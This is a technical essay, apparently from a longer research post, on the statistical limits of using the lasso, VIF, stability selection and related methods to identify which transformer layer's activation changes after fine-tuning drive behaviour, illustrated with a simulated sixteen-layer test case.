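The increase in distance also understates changes perpendicular to the existing difference. If the models differ by a vector of length 10 and the next layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 3, the distance increases by only about 0.4, to √109 ≈ 10.4.

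Measuring the length of the added vector itself would fix this, but the length would still reflect changes to earlier layers, because a layer with unchanged weights adds a different vector when its input changes. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the later layers' contributions changed considerably. They changed much less when the skipped layer was in the second half. Changes to early layers would therefore contaminate the increments most, since they have the most layers left to pass through.

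Nuti and colleagues offer a cleaner increment. At each layer they take the tuned model's stream, h, and run both versions of the layer on it:

tₖ = fₖ(h; tuned weights) − fₖ(h; base weights)

If fine-tuning did not change a layer's weights, this difference is exactly zero, regardless of changes in earlier layers. In the three-layer toy network from the beginning, its length is |x| at layers 1 and 2, where the weights changed, and 0 at layer 3, whereas activation distance was positive at all three.

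Nuti and colleagues sum these differences over the layers to get one score per prompt, and do not use them to rank layers. Scaling all the differences up or down by as much as 25% changed how often models agreed with political and religious statements, which is good evidence that the differences matter for behaviour. But they could be highly correlated as predictors in a lasso, because a prompt that engages the tuned behaviour may do so at many layers. In the toy network, the values for layers 1 and 2 are identical on every prompt, so the lasso could not separate them.

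### The one-layer test case

Since nobody has published the real correlations, it helps to have an artificial case in which the right answer is known. Take 80 prompts and 16 standardised layer distances, numbered 1 to 16. Only layer 8 matters:

y = 0.5 x₈ + noise

The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, twice the size of the effect. The distances at layers i and j have correlation ρ^|i − j|. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring layers, 0.81 between layers two apart, and 0.21 between layers 1 and 16. With ρ = 0.99, even layers 1 and 16 have a correlation of 0.86.

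Layer 8 has a fairly strong effect, explaining 20% of the variance in the outcome and correlating with it at 0.45. Layer 7 has no effect, but it still correlates with the outcome at 0.40 when ρ is 0.9 and at 0.44 when ρ is 0.99.

The two values of ρ are reasonable if distances are about as similar as activation vectors. Applying the effective-depth formula to the sixteen distances gives 2.35 for ρ = 0.9 and 1.11 for ρ = 0.99. Both 16-layer models that Gahtan and colleagues measured have effective depths between these values. For neighbouring layers, 0.9 is somewhat lenient because it corresponds to a CKA of 0.81, which is below the lowest adjacent-layer mean among the sixteen models, 0.856.

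The constant rate of decay is a simplification. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) compares all pairs of layers and finds that similarity falls with distance at different rates in different models. An overall difference between prompts would also keep distant layers more correlated than they are in the test case at ρ = 0.9.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) is a standard measure of the effect of such correlations. It is the factor by which a layer's correlation with the other predictors multiplies the variance of its coefficient in ordinary least squares. For layer 8, the VIF is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variance in that layer's distance explained by a regression on the other fifteen layers' distances.

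In the test case, only the two neighbours help to predict an interior layer, and they leave a share (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) of its variance unexplained. The VIF is therefore

(1 + ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

which is about 9.5 for ρ = 0.9 and 99.5 for ρ = 0.99. For comparison, the model of independent, equal updates gives a VIF of 2k at an interior layer k. Once the neighbouring sums are known, the remaining variance is v/2, out of a total of kv. At layer 8 that makes 16.

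The table shows what this does to an ordinary regression on all sixteen layers.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIF of layer 8 | 1 | 9.5 | 99.5 |
| Typical standard error of layer 8's coefficient (true value 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.39 | 1.27 |
| Chance that a 5% test detects layer 8 | 97% | 25% | 7% |
| Prompts needed for a standard error of 0.13 | 80 | about 600 | about 6,200 |
| Typical standard error of the sum of all sixteen coefficients | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

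At ρ = 0.99 the test detects layer 8 only slightly more often than it would flag a layer with no effect. But the sum of the coefficients is easier to estimate when the layers are correlated. With 80 prompts, one could be confident that the stream's overall movement predicts behaviour and still have almost no idea which layer is responsible.

More prompts reduce the variance of a coefficient, but the VIF multiplies that variance at any sample size. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) points out that the variance grows without limit as the other predictors come closer to reproducing a predictor exactly, however large the dataset. In its example dataset on superconducting materials, one measure of atomic radius has a VIF of around 10,000.

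The interpretability paper *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) used this check in studying a neural network that navigates mazes towards a piece of cheese. Six distances in the maze each predicted the network's behaviour, and the researchers calculated the distances' VIFs before interpreting a joint regression. All six VIFs exceeded 4, the level the researchers took as a warning, and two were about 108, slightly higher than layer 8's VIF at ρ = 0.99.

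We can also use the VIF to estimate roughly how much increments could help. In OLMo-2-1B, the mean CKA of adjacent layers is 0.972 for the stream and 0.846 for the updates. If distances were as correlated as the stream and increments as correlated as the updates, and both followed the pattern of the test case, their VIFs would be about 70 and 12. Increments would then be a large improvement, but with 80 prompts a layer's coefficient would still have a standard error of about 0.44, nearly as large as the effect.

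These figures are for ordinary least squares, which estimates all sixteen coefficients. The lasso is designed for cases where most of them are zero, and in those cases it can sometimes find the right layer despite a high VIF. Whether it does so reliably as data grow depends on the irrepresentable condition, which limits how well the relevant layers can reproduce an irrelevant one.

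## When the lasso can find the right layers

A method is selection consistent if the probability that it keeps exactly the support (the predictors whose true coefficients are not zero) approaches one as the data grow. In the one-layer test case, the support is layer 8, so a selection-consistent lasso would almost always keep layer 8 and drop the other fifteen layers, given enough prompts. Accurate prediction does not guarantee this, because layer 7 predicts nearly as well as layer 8.

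Two teams independently worked out when the lasso has this property. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) studied networks of variables and regressed each variable on all the others to find its direct connections. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) studied ordinary linear regression. Both teams arrived at essentially the same restriction on the correlations between predictors, which Zhao and Yu named the irrepresentable condition.

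### The irrepresentable condition

Let A be the table of correlations among the relevant predictors, and A⁻¹ its matrix inverse. Let g be the list of signs of their true coefficients, +1 or −1 for each. For an irrelevant predictor j, let rⱼ be the list of its correlations with the relevant ones. The condition is that for every irrelevant j,

|rⱼ A⁻¹ g| < 1

The product rⱼA⁻¹ gives the coefficients from regressing predictor j on the relevant predictors. Multiplying by g adds these coefficients up, with a minus sign for any relevant predictor whose effect on the outcome is negative. The total has to lie between −1 and 1, and the margin is the distance from the largest absolute total to 1.

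The condition follows from how the lasso shrinks coefficients. Suppose there is so much data that noise averages out, and the lasso keeps exactly the right predictors. The penalty then lowers their coefficients by λA⁻¹g, which leaves part of the outcome unexplained. Predictor j has a covariance of λrⱼA⁻¹g with that part, and the lasso leaves j out only if this covariance is at most λ in absolute value. Dividing by λ gives the condition. Since λ cancels, changing the penalty level cannot make the condition hold.

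In the one-layer test case, A is the number 1, and the total for layer j is ρ raised to the power of its distance from layer 8. The largest total is ρ, at layers 7 and 9, so the margin is 1 − ρ, which is 0.1 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.01 for ρ = 0.99. The margin is positive for any correlation below 1, so high correlation alone does not violate the condition. Zhao and Yu prove that the condition holds whenever only one predictor matters. They also prove that it holds for the test case's pattern of correlations, regardless of how many layers matter or which ones.

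Zhao and Yu show that, for a fixed number of predictors, the condition is sufficient for selection consistency and, apart from borderline cases, necessary. The penalty level also has to fall towards zero as the sample size n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n. Statisticians still judge the lasso by these results. For example, *On Consistency of Signature Using Lasso* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies them to predictors computed from time series and finds that the lasso selects more reliably when the series are less correlated with each other.

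The margin can become much smaller when two layers matter. Suppose layers 7 and 9 both have positive effects and layer 8 has none. A regression of layer 8 on the other two gives each a coefficient of ρ/(1 + ρ²), so the total is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²) and layer 8's margin is

(1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ²)

This is about 0.0055 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.00005 for ρ = 0.99. The true correlations meet the condition in both cases, but a lasso uses the correlations in its sample, and with 80 prompts these vary by far more than that margin. The total for layer 8 would exceed 1 in about 32% of samples at ρ = 0.9 and 48% at ρ = 0.99.

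### Layer patterns that break the condition

Zhao and Yu give a small example in which the condition fails for the true correlations too. Two independent predictors, x₁ and x₂, affect the outcome. A third does not, but it is mostly a mixture of the first two:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where e is independent noise. If x₁ and x₂ have effects of the same sign, the total is 4/3. With coefficients of 2 and 3 and 1,000 observations, the lasso picked up x₃ first and never dropped it. The reason is that x₃ has a covariance of 10/3 with the outcome, more than either of the predictors that produce it. With coefficients of −2 and 3 the two parts of x₃ work against each other, the total is 0, and the lasso can find the right pair.

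A layer would resemble x₃ if its distance combined two changes that affect behaviour. Suppose tuning changed one early component that responds to requests for help and another that responds to harmful requests, and a later layer's distance reflected both changes. If both affected behaviour in the same direction, the lasso could select the later layer because its distance summarises the two changes.

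Neighbouring layers can also break the condition in a less obvious way. When layers 7 and 9 matter and have effects of the same sign, the total for layer 8 is

(r₇₈ + r₈₉) / (1 + r₇₉)

where r₇₈ is the correlation between the distances at layers 7 and 8, and so on. Suppose both neighbouring pairs correlate at 0.99. In the test case layers 7 and 9 then correlate at 0.9801, and the condition just holds. If they correlated at 0.979 instead, it would fail.

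The total exceeds 1 exactly when the change in standardised distance from layer 7 to layer 8 is positively correlated with the change from layer 8 to layer 9. In that case, a prompt whose distance rises relative to other prompts at one layer tends to keep rising at the next. Distances that develop smoothly with depth would behave this way. Gahtan and colleagues found that the updates of adjacent layers are similar, which makes this plausible for real models, although they compared update vectors in a single model and their measure does not distinguish positive from negative similarity. An analyst with the table of distances can check the condition from three correlations.

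More data does not help when the condition fails. *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery* (Wainwright, 2009) proves that the lasso then has at most a 50% chance of selecting the right predictors with the right signs, at any sample size and any penalty level chosen in advance. The result applies to the correlations in the sample, so it covers the 32% and 48% of samples above.

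The lasso's answer can still be useful in such cases. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (Meinshausen and Yu, 2009) showed that under weaker conditions the lasso keeps all the important predictors and adds a limited number of irrelevant ones, usually with small coefficients. The paper illustrates this with a problem from astrophysics, detecting frequencies that lie close together, which resembles separating neighbouring layers. Under these conditions, the selected set contains the important layers but may include others. But the result requires that small groups of predictors not be near-copies of each other, so it doesn't apply to layers that correlate at 0.99.

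### How strong the effect must be

A relevant predictor also needs a large enough coefficient to survive the penalty. Since the lasso lowers the coefficients by λA⁻¹g, relevant predictor k stays in only if

|βₖ| > λ |(A⁻¹g)ₖ|

where βₖ is its true coefficient and (A⁻¹g)ₖ is the k-th entry in the list A⁻¹g. This is the minimum-signal requirement. In the test case it means that λ must be below 0.5. But λ also has to be large enough to keep out layers that correlate with the outcome by chance, and chance covariances are of the order of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Selection succeeds only if some λ satisfies both demands.

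Meinshausen and Bühlmann state the requirement in terms of partial correlation, which is the correlation between a predictor and the outcome after removing what the other predictors explain. In the test case, layer 8's effect is always 0.5, but its partial correlation with the outcome falls from 0.45 when the layers are uncorrelated to 0.16 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.05 at ρ = 0.99.

How much data this takes is the subject of Wainwright's work. In an earlier report version, Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, proved that in large problems the lasso can recover s relevant predictors out of p if n is larger than about

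2θ s log(p − s), with θ = Cmax / (η² Cmin)

Here η is the margin, Cmax is the largest eigenvalue of the full correlation table, and Cmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the table for the relevant predictors. The bound is inversely proportional to η², so halving the margin multiplies the bound by four. When the predictors are uncorrelated, Cmax, Cmin and θ are all 1 and the threshold is exact, so the lasso almost always fails with less data. The coefficients must also not be too small compared with λ.

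At ρ = 0.99, 1/η² is 10,000, which would suggest a hopeless amount of data for the test case. The bound is too pessimistic there, because the closer layer 7 is to layer 8, the less it can add by chance. Once layer 8 is accounted for, only a share 1 − ρ² of layer 7's variance remains to fit noise. The prompts needed therefore grow in proportion to

(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ)² = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

This is 19 at ρ = 0.9 and 199 at ρ = 0.99, compared with 1 for uncorrelated layers. Wainwright's published version allows for this by using the variance that remains in the irrelevant predictors. Neither version simulates the test case's pattern at correlations like those between layers; the 2006 report simulates it only at ρ = 0.10.

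The next table applies the same reasoning to three patterns of effects, each of size 0.5. It shows roughly how many prompts the lasso needs, even with the best possible λ, to exclude, in 95% of samples, the irrelevant layer it is most likely to select.

| Layers that matter | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 220 | 2,200 |
| Layers 7 and 9, same sign | 11,000 | 11 million |
| Layers 7 and 9, opposite signs | 6,000 | 5 million |

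When the two relevant layers have opposite signs, layer 8 is not a problem, because its total is 0. The difficulty is now the minimum signal, because the two relevant layers nearly cancel and, at ρ = 0.99, the penalty lowers each coefficient by about 50λ instead of λ. Keeping both layers requires λ below 0.01, and a penalty that weak excludes layers 6 and 10 only with millions of prompts. Opposite signs would arise if behaviour depended on how much the distance grows between layers 7 and 9.

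A true claim that one layer matters is therefore much easier to establish than a claim about two nearby layers, but an analyst doesn't know beforehand which case applies.

### Naming one layer with 80 prompts

When the lasso keeps exactly one layer, that layer always has the largest correlation with the outcome, in absolute value. The reasoning is the same as for layers 7 and 8 in Chaudhury's result. With cⱼ again as the slope from regressing the outcome on layer j alone, which is proportional to their correlation, layer j stays out beside a single surviving layer k only if

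|cⱼ| ≤ λ + |r| (|cₖ| − λ) ≤ |cₖ|

where r is the correlation between the two layers. The reverse also holds. As the analyst lowers λ from a high value, the layer with the largest correlation enters first and is alone until the next one enters.

If the fifteen zeros in Chaudhury's table are exact, the lasso found the same layer that sorting the sixteen correlations would have, and it gave no further evidence that layer 8 matters more than its neighbours.

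This makes the error rate in the test case easy to calculate. The slope of layer 8 exceeds that of layer 7 by β(1 − ρ) on average, where β is layer 8's effect. The noise in this difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n). The chance that layer 7 nevertheless correlates better with the outcome is about

Φ( −(β/σ) √(n(1 − ρ)/2) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the test case β/σ is 0.5 and n is 80.

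| | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 correlates better than layer 8 | 16% | 38% |
| Layer 8 beats both neighbours | 71% | 39% |
| Layer 8 beats all fifteen other layers | 64% | 17% |
| Prompts needed to cut the first figure to 5% | 220 | 2,200 |

At ρ = 0.99, in about 83% of samples, no penalty level selects exactly layer 8. A random guess would be right 6% of the time, so the data do carry some information, but a paper that reported the single surviving layer would usually name the wrong one. Even with 2,200 prompts, the lasso would pick one of the two neighbours instead of layer 8 in about 10% of samples. The formula also implies that if the effect were half as large, the same reliability would take four times as many prompts.

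A better method could do little about this. Suppose exactly one of the sixteen layers matters, and all are equally plausible beforehand, with the same range of possible effects. Then the layer with the largest correlation is also the most probable one given the data, so no other rule can pick the right layer more often, averaged over the sixteen possibilities. Doing better requires more prompts, a less noisy outcome or outside information about the layers.

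### Why cross-validation keeps too many predictors

Some penalty level might select the right layer, but the analyst still has to find it. Cross-validation is meant to find the penalty that predicts best, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that this penalty can select the wrong variables. In their example, all the variables are uncorrelated except for one pair, yet the probability that this penalty selects a wrong set approaches one as the number of variables grows with the sample. Even with a fixed number of variables, the probability of including irrelevant ones does not fall to zero as the sample grows. A larger penalty can give consistent selection.

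Accurate prediction and correct selection conflict because the lasso uses one number, λ, both to exclude predictors and to shrink the coefficients of those it keeps. A large λ keeps irrelevant predictors out, but it also shrinks the relevant coefficients, which makes predictions worse. A smaller λ shrinks them less but lets in some irrelevant predictors with tiny coefficients. These barely affect predictions, but each one is a selection error.

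In the test case with uncorrelated layers and 80 prompts, the best penalty λ for prediction is about 0.15. At that level each irrelevant layer has a 19% chance of being selected, so the lasso keeps almost three of them on average and selects layer 8 alone in only about 4% of samples. Raising λ to 0.33 increases that share to about 89%, but it also shrinks layer 8's coefficient from 0.5 to 0.17 on average and raises the expected squared prediction error from about 1.05 to 1.12. Collecting more prompts while still choosing λ for prediction would not help, because the best λ and the chance correlations shrink at the same rate.

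The one-standard-error rule rightly chooses a larger penalty, but it doesn't base the size of the increase on the risk of a wrong selection. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009) also distinguishes predicting well from identifying the predictors that matter, and calls correlation among predictors a "notorious difficulty" for identifying them.

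Chaudhury used the minimum-error rule, which usually keeps too many predictors, but it kept only one layer. One explanation is that the distances predicted the outcome so weakly that cross-validation chose a penalty almost large enough to set every coefficient to zero. Another is that one layer had a strong effect and its neighbours added nothing. Chaudhury doesn't report the penalty level or the cross-validated error, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

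### Simulations with correlated predictors

Zhao and Yu tested how well the margin predicts success in finite samples. They drew 100 random correlation tables for 32 predictors, five of which mattered. For each table they ran 1,000 simulations with 100 observations and very little noise, and checked whether any penalty level gave the right set with the right signs. Some penalty level nearly always did when the margin was above 0.2, but rarely when it was below −0.3. The success rate rose most steeply around a margin of zero. The margin was negative in 67 of the 100 tables.

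They also counted how often the condition held in random correlation tables of different sizes. With 16 predictors, it held in 93.7% of tables when two predictors mattered, 44.9% when four did and 8.9% when eight did. Random tables look nothing like the correlations between layers, so these percentages don't carry over to a transformer, but they do show that the condition is much harder to meet when more predictors matter. If tuning affects behaviour through half of the layers, an analyst should not assume the condition holds.

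A positive margin can still be too small to help. In *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, Fan, Ke and Wang (2016) simulated 200 equally correlated predictors, at correlations from 0 to 0.95. Ten of the predictors mattered, with coefficients between 2 and 5, and each of the 200 runs at each correlation had 100 observations. As the correlation rose, the lasso selected larger models, added false predictors earlier, and recovered the true set less often. They conclude that there is little hope of exact recovery when predictors are highly correlated. The irrepresentable condition holds for the true correlations at every level they tried, but at 0.95 the margin is only about 0.005.

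The largest simulation study is *Numerical Characterization of Support Recovery in Sparse Regression with Correlated Design* (Kumar, Bhattacharyya and Bouchard, 2021). It compared five regression methods, each with five ways of choosing the penalty, in over 28 million fits. The simulations had 500 predictors and between 2 and 16 observations per predictor; the test case has five. They covered 80 correlation structures, including ones where correlation decays with distance, as in the test case.

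Cross-validation kept more false predictors than the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of log n for every predictor in the model. The best results came from combining BIC, or a related Bayesian rule, with a method called SCAD. SCAD's penalty resembles the lasso's for small coefficients but stops growing for large ones, so it shrinks strong effects less.

Every method in the simulations became worse at finding the relevant predictors once the problem passed a certain difficulty. Kumar and colleagues measure difficulty by multiplying the smallest squared coefficient by the smallest share of variance that a wrong set of predictors leaves unexplained in the relevant ones, then dividing by the noise variance. Lower values mean harder problems. For the test case the value is 0.25 × (1 − ρ²), or about 0.05 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.005 at ρ = 0.99. The methods still did fairly well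 on hard problems when few predictors mattered. But the signal had at least as much variance as the noise in all the simulations, while in the test case it has only a quarter as much.

### Four repairs on the test case

Statisticians have proposed several changes to the lasso that weaken or avoid the irrepresentable condition. The adaptive lasso first computes a rough estimate of every coefficient and then penalises predictor j by

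λ |bⱼ| / |b̂ⱼ|^μ

where bⱼ is the coefficient to be chosen, b̂ⱼ is the rough estimate and μ is a positive number, often 1. Predictors that look weak in the first step get a heavier penalty. As the data grow, the rough estimates for irrelevant predictors approach zero, so their penalties become very large relative to the others and even a small margin becomes a large one.

With 80 prompts, this backfires in the test case. If the rough estimates come from ordinary least squares, the variance inflation described earlier makes them very noisy. Layer 7's estimate is larger in absolute value than layer 8's in 28% of samples at ρ = 0.9 and 47% at ρ = 0.99, whereas its correlation with the outcome is stronger than layer 8's in only 16% and 38%. Since the correlations are nearly tied, which layer enters first depends largely on the noisy weights. Single-layer regressions would give less noisy rough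 estimates, but then the same layer would enter first as in the ordinary lasso.

Xue and Qu (2017), in *Variable Selection for Highly Correlated Predictors*, argue that the adaptive lasso and SCAD are unsuitable when relevant and irrelevant predictors are strongly correlated. Their alternative multiplies each predictor by the square root of the share of its variance that the other predictors leave unexplained, then applies the lasso. This favours predictors that the others explain poorly.

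In a stack of layers, the first and last have only one neighbour each, so the other layers reproduce them less well. At ρ = 0.99, this gives layers 1 and 16 a scale about 1.4 times that of layer 8. Layer 1 still correlates at 0.93 with layer 8, so its total in the irrepresentable condition becomes about 1.3. The method would therefore select layer 1 before layer 8, even with unlimited data. This doesn't happen at ρ = 0.9, because layer 1's correlation with layer 8 is only 0.48.

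The elastic net takes a different approach and adds a ridge penalty to the lasso's:

λ₁ Σ|bⱼ| + ½λ₂ Σbⱼ²

Hussami and Tibshirani (2013), in *A Component Lasso*, explain that the second term reduces the effective correlations between predictors and gives highly correlated predictors similar coefficients. This stabilises the coefficients, but it makes the elastic net worse at isolating one layer. With no noise, layer 7 stays out of the test case only if

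λ₂ (0.5ρ − λ₁) ≤ λ₁ (1 − ρ)

For λ₁ = 0.1, this limits λ₂ to about 0.03 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.0025 at ρ = 0.99. With any larger ridge penalty, the regression also selects layer 7, because shrinking layer 8's coefficient leaves part of its effect to be explained by neighbouring layers.

Hussami and Tibshirani's simulations show the same tendency. They used eight predictors in two groups of four, with correlations of 0.8 within each group. Two predictors in each group mattered. Over 100 runs with 20 training observations, the median false-positive rate was 0.40 for the lasso and 0.50 for the elastic net. Ridge regression, which keeps all eight predictors, also had a median of 0.50, so the elastic net was probably removing very little. Neither the lasso nor the elastic net typically missed a relevant predictor. Selecting layers 6 to 10 with an elastic net would be a reasonable result for someone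 who wants to know the rough region, as long as they don't claim that each of the five layers matters.

Fan and colleagues propose factor adjustment, which tries to remove the correlation between predictors before selecting among them. It assumes that a few common factors cause most of the correlation and that what remains is only weakly correlated. The analyst estimates the factors by principal component analysis, subtracts them from every predictor, and runs the lasso on the remainders with the factors included as extra, unpenalised predictors. For activation distances, the first factor would probably be how strongly a prompt engages the tuned behaviour at all layers. Removing it would test whether layer 8 predicts anything beyond the model's overall movement.

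In the test case at ρ = 0.99, the first factor is close to the average of the sixteen distances. Subtracting that average lowers the correlation between layers 7 and 8 from 0.99 to about 0.65. But only about 3% of layer 8's variance remains, so an effect of 0.5 per standard deviation shrinks to about 0.08. Layer 7 still beats layer 8 in about 38% of samples, the same as before the adjustment. The evidence for preferring layer 8 comes from the difference between the two layers' distances, and subtracting the same factor from both doesn't change that difference.

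Factor adjustment could still improve the lasso's choice in large samples, because with a wider margin the lasso finds the right layers at more penalty levels. An analyst can refit the lasso on random subsets of the prompts to estimate how often another set of 80 prompts would have led to a different layer, which none of these methods measures.

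## Stability selection and split votes

Stability selection is a standard way to do this refitting. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, designed it as an addition to the lasso or to any other selection method. With sixteen layers and 80 prompts, it works as follows:

1. Draw 40 of the 80 prompts at random, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on those 40 prompts and record which layers it keeps.
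3. Repeat this about 100 times, with a new random half each time.
4. For each layer, compute the selection frequency, which is the share of half-samples in which the lasso kept it.
5. Report the layers whose frequency reaches a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

The analyst also decides how many layers each run may keep. For a claim about a single layer, the natural choice is to lower the penalty level until the first layer enters. Each run on a half-sample then selects one layer, so the selection frequencies add up to 1 and at most one layer can pass a threshold above 0.5. Running a hundred lassos on a table this small takes seconds. Chaudhury does not report any resampling.

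Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. They kept six genes related to the outcome and made the rest irrelevant by shuffling them across samples. The lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the six relevant genes above every shuffled one. But the shuffling also removed any correlation between the irrelevant genes and the six relevant ones, so the experiment had nothing like a layer 7 that closely tracks layer 8.

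### The bound for sixteen layers

The method's main attraction is a guarantee about errors. Let p be the number of predictors, q the average number that each run keeps, τ the threshold, and V the number of irrelevant predictors that pass it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, under two assumptions,

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1) p)

With 16 layers, one selection per run and a threshold of 0.6, the bound is 1/(0.2 × 16), or about 0.31. Since only one layer can pass, this is also a bound on the probability of naming a wrong layer, and 31% is high for a published claim. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the bound to 0.08, and even a threshold of 1, which requires every half-sample to agree, gives 1/16, or 0.0625. The bound was designed for problems with hundreds or thousands of predictors, where dividing by the number of predictors makes it small.

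The bound gets much worse when each run keeps more layers. If each run kept four layers, the bound at a threshold of 0.6 would be 5. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) notes that the bounded quantity can exceed one because it is an expected number of errors, not a probability.

One of the two assumptions, that the lasso does no worse than random guessing, is mild. The other is exchangeability, which means that relabelling the irrelevant predictors would not change the probability of any pattern of wrong selections. It holds if the irrelevant predictors are independent of everything else, or if they all correlate equally with one another and with the relevant ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is "perhaps stronger than one would wish".

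Layers in a stack are not interchangeable in this sense. In the one-layer test case at ρ = 0.9, layers 1 and 7 are both irrelevant, but the regression selects layer 7, which is next to the relevant layer, in about 13% of half-samples and layer 1 in only 1% or 2%.

The bound can fail when exchangeability does not hold. Suppose layer 8 has a strong effect, layer 7 is almost an exact copy of it, and the other fourteen layers are unrelated to both. The regression then selects layer 7 or layer 8 in every half-sample. The half-samples all come from the same 80 prompts, so if layer 7 happens to fit those prompts slightly better, it has an advantage in every half-sample and can get more than half the votes. Across samples of 80 prompts, its selection frequency is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it passes a threshold of 0.6 in about 40% of samples, more than the 31% that the bound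 allows.

The same example shows a limit of resampling in general. One of the two copies passes a selection frequency of 0.6 in 80% of samples and 0.9 in 20%, although chance alone decides which copy it is. A high selection frequency therefore shows that the result doesn't depend on a few of the 80 prompts, but it is weaker evidence that another 80 prompts would give the same layer.

### A guarantee without exchangeability

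Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by changing how the half-samples are drawn and what counts as an error. They split the data randomly into two halves 50 times and ran the lasso on each half.

Because the two halves share no prompts, their results are independent. If one half-sample picks a given layer with probability P, both halves pick it with probability P². A layer that 60% of the half-samples pick must have won both halves in at least 20% of the splits, since there are not enough votes otherwise. In general that share is at least 2τ − 1. A share that averages P² can reach 2τ − 1 with probability at most

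P² / (2τ − 1)

so this is also a bound on the chance that the layer passes the threshold. It holds for any predictors, however correlated.

Shah and Samworth add these chances over all predictors with a low selection probability, by default those below the average, q/p. For 16 layers and one selection per run, the cut-off is 1/16, or 6.25%. The expected number of layers below this cut-off that pass a threshold of 0.6 is again at most 0.31. This bound falls to about 0.16 if the share of splits in which both halves agree on a layer has a single-peaked distribution.

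An error here means reporting a layer that the lasso rarely picks, not one that has no effect. Shah and Samworth argue that this is the most one can ask of resampling, because it can only show which predictors the lasso tends to choose. If the lasso often chooses the wrong predictor, resampling confirms that choice. Layer 7 in the test case has a selection probability above 6.25% at both values of ρ, so reporting it would not count as an error even if it had no effect. The guarantee is sound, but it doesn't cover reporting a layer that has no effect, which is the mistake that matters most for a claim about layer 8.

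Their simulations used correlations that decay with distance, as in the test case, but with 1,000 or 2,000 predictors. At correlations of 0.75 and above, the method found fewer of the relevant predictors. At 0.9, it still found a sizeable share of those it would have found with the best possible threshold. That comparison leaves out the relevant predictors it would miss even with that threshold, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works when predictors are near copies of each other.

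### How a real effect can miss the threshold

Shah and Samworth also describe how highly correlated variables "split the vote". Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that this happens. In their theorem, the outcome depends on a hidden quantity and on an observed predictor with a slightly weaker effect. The analyst has two measurements of the hidden quantity, each with a little independent noise. As the sample grows and the measurement noise shrinks, the lasso almost always picks one of the measurements first and the weaker predictor second. It is equally likely to pick either measurement.

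If each run keeps two predictors, the expected selection frequency approaches 1 for the weaker predictor and one half for each of the two measurements. Stability selection then ranks the weaker predictor first, even though either measurement would predict the outcome better.

The theorem covers only a narrow range of effect sizes, but a simulation shows the same problem in a more ordinary setting. Faletto and Bien generated 200 observations of 100 predictors. Ten were proxies that each correlated at 0.9 with a hidden variable, which had a coefficient of 1.5. Ten others had direct effects with coefficients from 0.32 to 1, and 80 were irrelevant. Over 1,000 runs, stability selection selected none of the proxies and predicted worse than the plain lasso at most model sizes. It was also the most stable method at most sizes because it consistently ignored the proxies.

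The same could happen with layers. Suppose tuning shifts the residual stream in the middle of the network, and the distances at layers 6 to 10 all reflect the shift about equally well. With one vote per half-sample, each of these five layers gets 20% of the votes on average, and usually none reaches the 0.6 threshold. If each run kept two layers, layer 1 could be the only one to pass the threshold, despite its weaker effect, because it has fewer close substitutes. The analyst might then report that tuning acts at the bottom of the network.

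In the test case, one layer is the right one, but it still does badly. The next table gives the approximate chance that the lasso picks each layer first in a half-sample of 40 prompts.

| Layer picked | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 43% | 12% |
| Layer 7 (layer 9 is about the same) | 13% | 8% |
| Any of layers 6 to 10 | 80% | 41% |

At ρ = 0.99, Shah and Samworth's inequality limits the chance that layer 8 passes a threshold of 0.6 to 0.12²/0.2, or about 7%. At ρ = 0.9, layer 8 is more likely to pass that threshold, but it passes a threshold of 0.9 in at most 23% of samples. Halving the data is part of the problem. With all 80 prompts, the lasso picks layer 8 first in 64% of samples at ρ = 0.9 and 17% at ρ = 0.99.

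Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a variant, the randomised lasso, which also gives each predictor a random penalty in each run. They prove that it can find the right predictors when the irrepresentable condition fails, provided that no small group of predictors is close to redundant. This would help with a layer whose distance mixes two real effects, because the random penalties sometimes exclude that layer. It would not help with near copies such as layers 7 and 8, which are almost tied. Whichever gets the lower random penalty is usually selected, so the votes split more evenly than they would without random penalties.

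### Counting votes for groups of layers

Faletto and Bien's remedy is cluster stability selection. The analyst divides the predictors into clusters and records, for each cluster, the share of half-samples in which the lasso keeps at least one member. For prediction, the analyst averages the members of each chosen cluster, weighting them equally or in proportion to their selection frequencies, or uses only the most frequently selected member.

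In the simulation with ten proxies, this method selected the hidden signal and predicted better than both the lasso and ordinary stability selection. Faletto and Bien also applied it to 1,000 genetic variants in 1,058 samples of a small flowering plant. Variants close together on the genome tend to be correlated, much like neighbouring layers. The version with weighted averages gave the best predictions of flowering time.

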